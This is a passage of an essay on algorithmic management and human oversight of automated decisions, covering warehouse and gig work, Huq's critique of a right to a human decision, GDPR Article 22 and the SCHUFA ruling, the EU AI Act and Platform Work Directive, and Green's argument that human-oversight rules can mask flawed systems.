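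This looks like a moral crumple zone, but federal investigators found that the driver had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. People who supervise automation tend to stop paying attention, and the investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about this. The driver and Uber could both be at fault. Elish's idea is most useful as a reason to ask how much control each person had, and it does not excuse everyone who works with a machine.

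A fair test of blame is whether a careful person with the same information and time could have prevented the harm. By that standard, if a referee has five minutes to review a ruling and misses an error that only a full reading of the transcript would reveal, the blame belongs to the officials who set the five-minute target rather than to the referee.

### Workers who serve the machine

The writer Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a person who serves a machine, a play on the "centaurs" of freestyle chess, in which the machine assists the person. *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI*, a 2021 post on his blog Pluralistic, gives the example of warehouse robots that can carry heavy loads for miles but can't reliably pick up objects of different shapes. People therefore stand and pick items at a pace the robots set.

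Doctorow cites Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times*, who reported that workers picked about 100 items an hour when they walked around the warehouse and more than 300 in the automated system. He also cites an investigation by the news organisation Reveal that linked automation in Amazon's warehouses to higher injury rates. Tripling the number of items someone picks could plausibly strain the body, but automated warehouses may differ in other ways, so the link doesn't prove that automation caused the injuries. Another Pluralistic post describes automated systems that dictate Amazon delivery drivers' routes, how they accelerate and where they look.

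Doctorow blames power rather than automation. A person can ignore a navigation app on a private trip, while a delivery driver may lose work for ignoring the same software. The driver can want discretion without being better than the software at choosing routes. An algorithm may be excellent at maximising deliveries per hour, but the driver is the one who gets hurt if the pace is too high.

The evidence on how such work affects people is mixed. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, notes that warehouses may rival call centres as the places where algorithms monitor and manage people most closely. Warehouse software regularly calculates each worker's productivity and pace, and managers judge workers mainly by preset targets. The study also cites Kusk and Bossen's research on a milder form of control, which they call "lenient algorithmic management". The Alibaba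 packers described earlier worked faster once the company adjusted its algorithm to what they could actually do.

Some workers under algorithmic management are fairly content. In 2019 Thor Berger, Carl Benedikt Frey and two co-authors, one of whom worked for Uber, published a survey of Uber drivers in London. The drivers reported higher life satisfaction than other London workers, but also more anxiety. People who value flexible hours may choose this work, so the survey doesn't show that Uber made them satisfied. But it is evidence against the idea that people who take instructions from an app must be miserable.

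*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 464 Indian gig workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel delivery to examine whether fair pay, training and useful feedback still help when an algorithm closely controls the work. It used a statistical model to estimate how strongly such support was linked to better performance and wellbeing through workers' sense that they and the platform had obligations to each other.

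| Algorithmic control reported by the worker | Estimated effect of support on performance, through this feeling |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.088 |
| Middle half | 0.041 |
| Highest quarter | 0.092 |

The effect on wellbeing stayed about the same at every level of control, which doesn't fit the view that close algorithmic control cancels out the benefits of decent treatment. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that moderate control is worst for performance because workers face constraints they can't interpret, while strict control can work if the rules are clear and workers can challenge decisions.

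The survey doesn't test that explanation, because its questions mainly measured how strict the control was rather than how clear it was. The dip in the middle also disappeared in one check, which used a simpler statistical method. Workers rated their own performance, and all the answers came from a single survey, so the results may not reflect cause and effect. Most importantly, the study estimated how well support works at each level of control, not whether control itself makes people better or worse off. Workers under strict control could be much less happy overall and still benefit from support as much as anyone else.

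A better test would change one feature at a time. A delivery company could randomly let some drivers reject routes without penalty, leave pay rates and the software unchanged, and then compare injuries, earnings, wellbeing and delivery times. If the drivers who could reject routes were safer and happier and deliveries hardly slowed, the company would have little excuse for denying drivers the choice.

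### Decision subjects and the demand for a human

The mere-means objection applies less well to the people an algorithm judges than to workers. A bank that refuses someone a loan is not obviously using that person for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts using a person with pushing a spectator aside to reach a child in danger, which treats the spectator as an obstacle rather than a means. A company comes closer to using people when it trains a model on their records in order to judge others, though the encyclopedia leaves open whether using information about someone counts as using them. The clearest case of using people would be a court that jailed some defendants at random to test an algorithm.

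People more often complain that a machine hasn't judged them as individuals. The best example supporting this complaint in *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

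Huq, a law professor, doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. People design and train every automated system, so the right is meaningful only if it requires a person to exercise judgement after the machine has classified someone. Huq considers several reasons for requiring this and finds none sufficient.

One objection is that people want to take part in decisions about themselves. Huq observes that the law often lets others speak for them, as when a lawyer represents a defendant. Another objection is that the state owes people reasons. But officials make many decisions without giving any, and an algorithm's designers have at least had to decide in advance what it should consider. That reply doesn't help someone in Taylor's position, because even excellent reasons for checking criminal records can't justify refusing a person whose record the system got wrong.

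The demand to be judged as an individual is harder to define. Suppose a score gives a defendant a 30% risk of missing court because 30 in 100 similar people did. The defendant can object to being judged by what other people did. But a judge who distrusts nervous defendants also relies on a belief about other people, usually without having counted how many of them miss court. Huq adds that a machine can also use facts about the individual, if someone supplies them.

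Huq accepts that statistics are a poor basis for deciding what someone did in the past. Suppose an inspector fines every passenger on a train because 90% of them haven't paid. Passengers then have no reason to buy a ticket, because they will be fined either way. Huq treats this as a problem for the state, which wants to deter fare-dodging, and not as grounds for an individual's complaint. This seems to dismiss the individual's complaint too quickly, because honest passengers have a strong interest in being able to avoid a fine by paying. But the argument concerns blame for past acts, while most of the government algorithms Huq discusses make predictions. It would also apply to a human inspector who used the same statistic.

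### If human judgement makes decisions worse

Insisting on human judgement can harm the people it is meant to respect. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm and seem to have jailed many of the wrong people. A defendant jailed by a judge's mistake gains little from knowing that a human made it. Huq concludes that, where machines are suitable, people might do better with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one from a system that uses sound data and meets common performance standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets Huq as favouring better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

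Dealing with a person is not always more respectful than dealing with an automated system. Huq mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. People who claim welfare benefits often feel stigmatised, and some might prefer a form on a screen to an interview with an official.

*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so machines are not necessarily an improvement even if human decisions are deeply flawed. For example, a judge may show mercy to a defendant whose child is dying, and a comparison of error rates might count this as a mistake. The argument is strongest where officials must weigh values, and weaker where a law requires only a prediction.

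The case against human judgement also depends on the facts. Child protection workers in Allegheny County caught many scores that were wrong because of a data fault. A right to challenge a decision is also different from a rule that a person must make every decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a right to challenge, modelled on due process.

A right to appeal to a human reviewer can be worth having even if it lowers overall accuracy. Suppose a machine assesses 1,000 benefit claims, of which 700 are valid. It wrongly refuses 30 valid claims and correctly refuses 280 invalid ones. All 310 people appeal to a human reviewer, who reverses 60% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the correct ones. The appeals give 18 people the benefits they were owed but give 28 others benefits they weren't owed, so the number of correct decisions falls from 950 to 940.

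Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, the appeals are still worthwhile if wrongly refusing someone is more than 28/18, or about 1.6, times as bad as wrongly paying someone. It probably is for people who may be unable to pay their rent. The same argument wouldn't justify letting reviewers reconsider claims the machine approved. A right of appeal therefore answers much of the complaint about being reduced to data while leaving most decisions to the machine, but only if the reviewer looks at the case afresh and claimants know how to appeal.

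### What European law requires

The best-known right to a human decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

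The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole, because a company could have an employee approve whatever the machine recommended. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general description, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

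The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender might not know how the agency had worked out the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a lender relies heavily on a score. A lender who refuses 95% of applicants with low scores might be copying the score, or might have refused nearly all of them anyway after reading their files. Experiments on advice have the same problem when they don't record people's answers before showing them the advice. A regulator could test a lender's reliance on the score by comparing the lender's decisions on similar files with and without it.

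In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 of the GDPR so that companies could rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that this right has failed to secure accurate decisions or protect dignity, and that the law needs ways to foster human agency besides putting a human in the loop.

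Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (which the Act mentions by name), disregard the system's output and stop it. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for these uses.

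Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice they received contained errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act could even strengthen a moral crumple zone, because a company that has warned its staff about automation bias can more easily blame them for accepting a wrong answer, even if they had no time to check it. The Act partly guards against this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

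The Platform Work Directive gives more specific protection to people who work through apps. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must tell workers about automated monitoring and decisions, and may not process data about their emotional state. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions, and platforms must not punish staff who override the system. This last rule addresses a weakness in Nevada's plan, where a referee might accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid an investigation.

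The directive addresses the complaint about domination especially well, because it limits a platform's power to end someone's livelihood without explanation. It also bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. But it covers only digital labour platforms, so when robots set a warehouse employee's pace, the employee must usually rely on other laws.

### When human oversight becomes an excuse

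Rules that require human oversight can make matters worse if the oversight doesn't work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) finds that most evidence suggests people can't reliably protect against an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. He also finds that because the rules assume people can, officials feel safe adopting flawed systems, and the vendors and policymakers responsible face less accountability for the harm.

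Suppose a city would reject a tool that wrongly refuses 10% of valid benefit claims, but accepts it when the vendor promises that a caseworker will check every refusal. If caseworkers catch only one wrongful refusal in ten, the city still refuses 9% of valid claims. It has adopted the tool because of oversight that barely helps claimants, and caseworkers can now be blamed for the errors.

Green proposes to put the burden on the agency instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green calls this a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight.

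Requiring agencies to prove that a new algorithm is suitable is a better response than simply adding another human check. But if existing human decisions face no such test, agencies may keep a worse process because it is familiar. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes under pressure from residents. The city went back to having people choose where to look, and they found far fewer defective pipes. An agency should therefore have to publish the error rate of its current process alongside that of the proposed one.

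Green's general verdict on human oversight may also be too pessimistic, because people have sometimes caught a machine's errors when they had their own access to the facts. But his proposal doesn't depend on that verdict, since an agency whose staff can catch errors should be able to show that they can. Nevada, for example, could take past cases in which experts agreed on the right ruling, insert errors into some of the draft decisions, and give the drafts to referees. It could then count how many errors the referees found in five minutes and how many correct drafts they wrongly changed. If they missed most of the errors, the state would have to give them more time, improve the tool or stop presenting their signatures as a safeguard.
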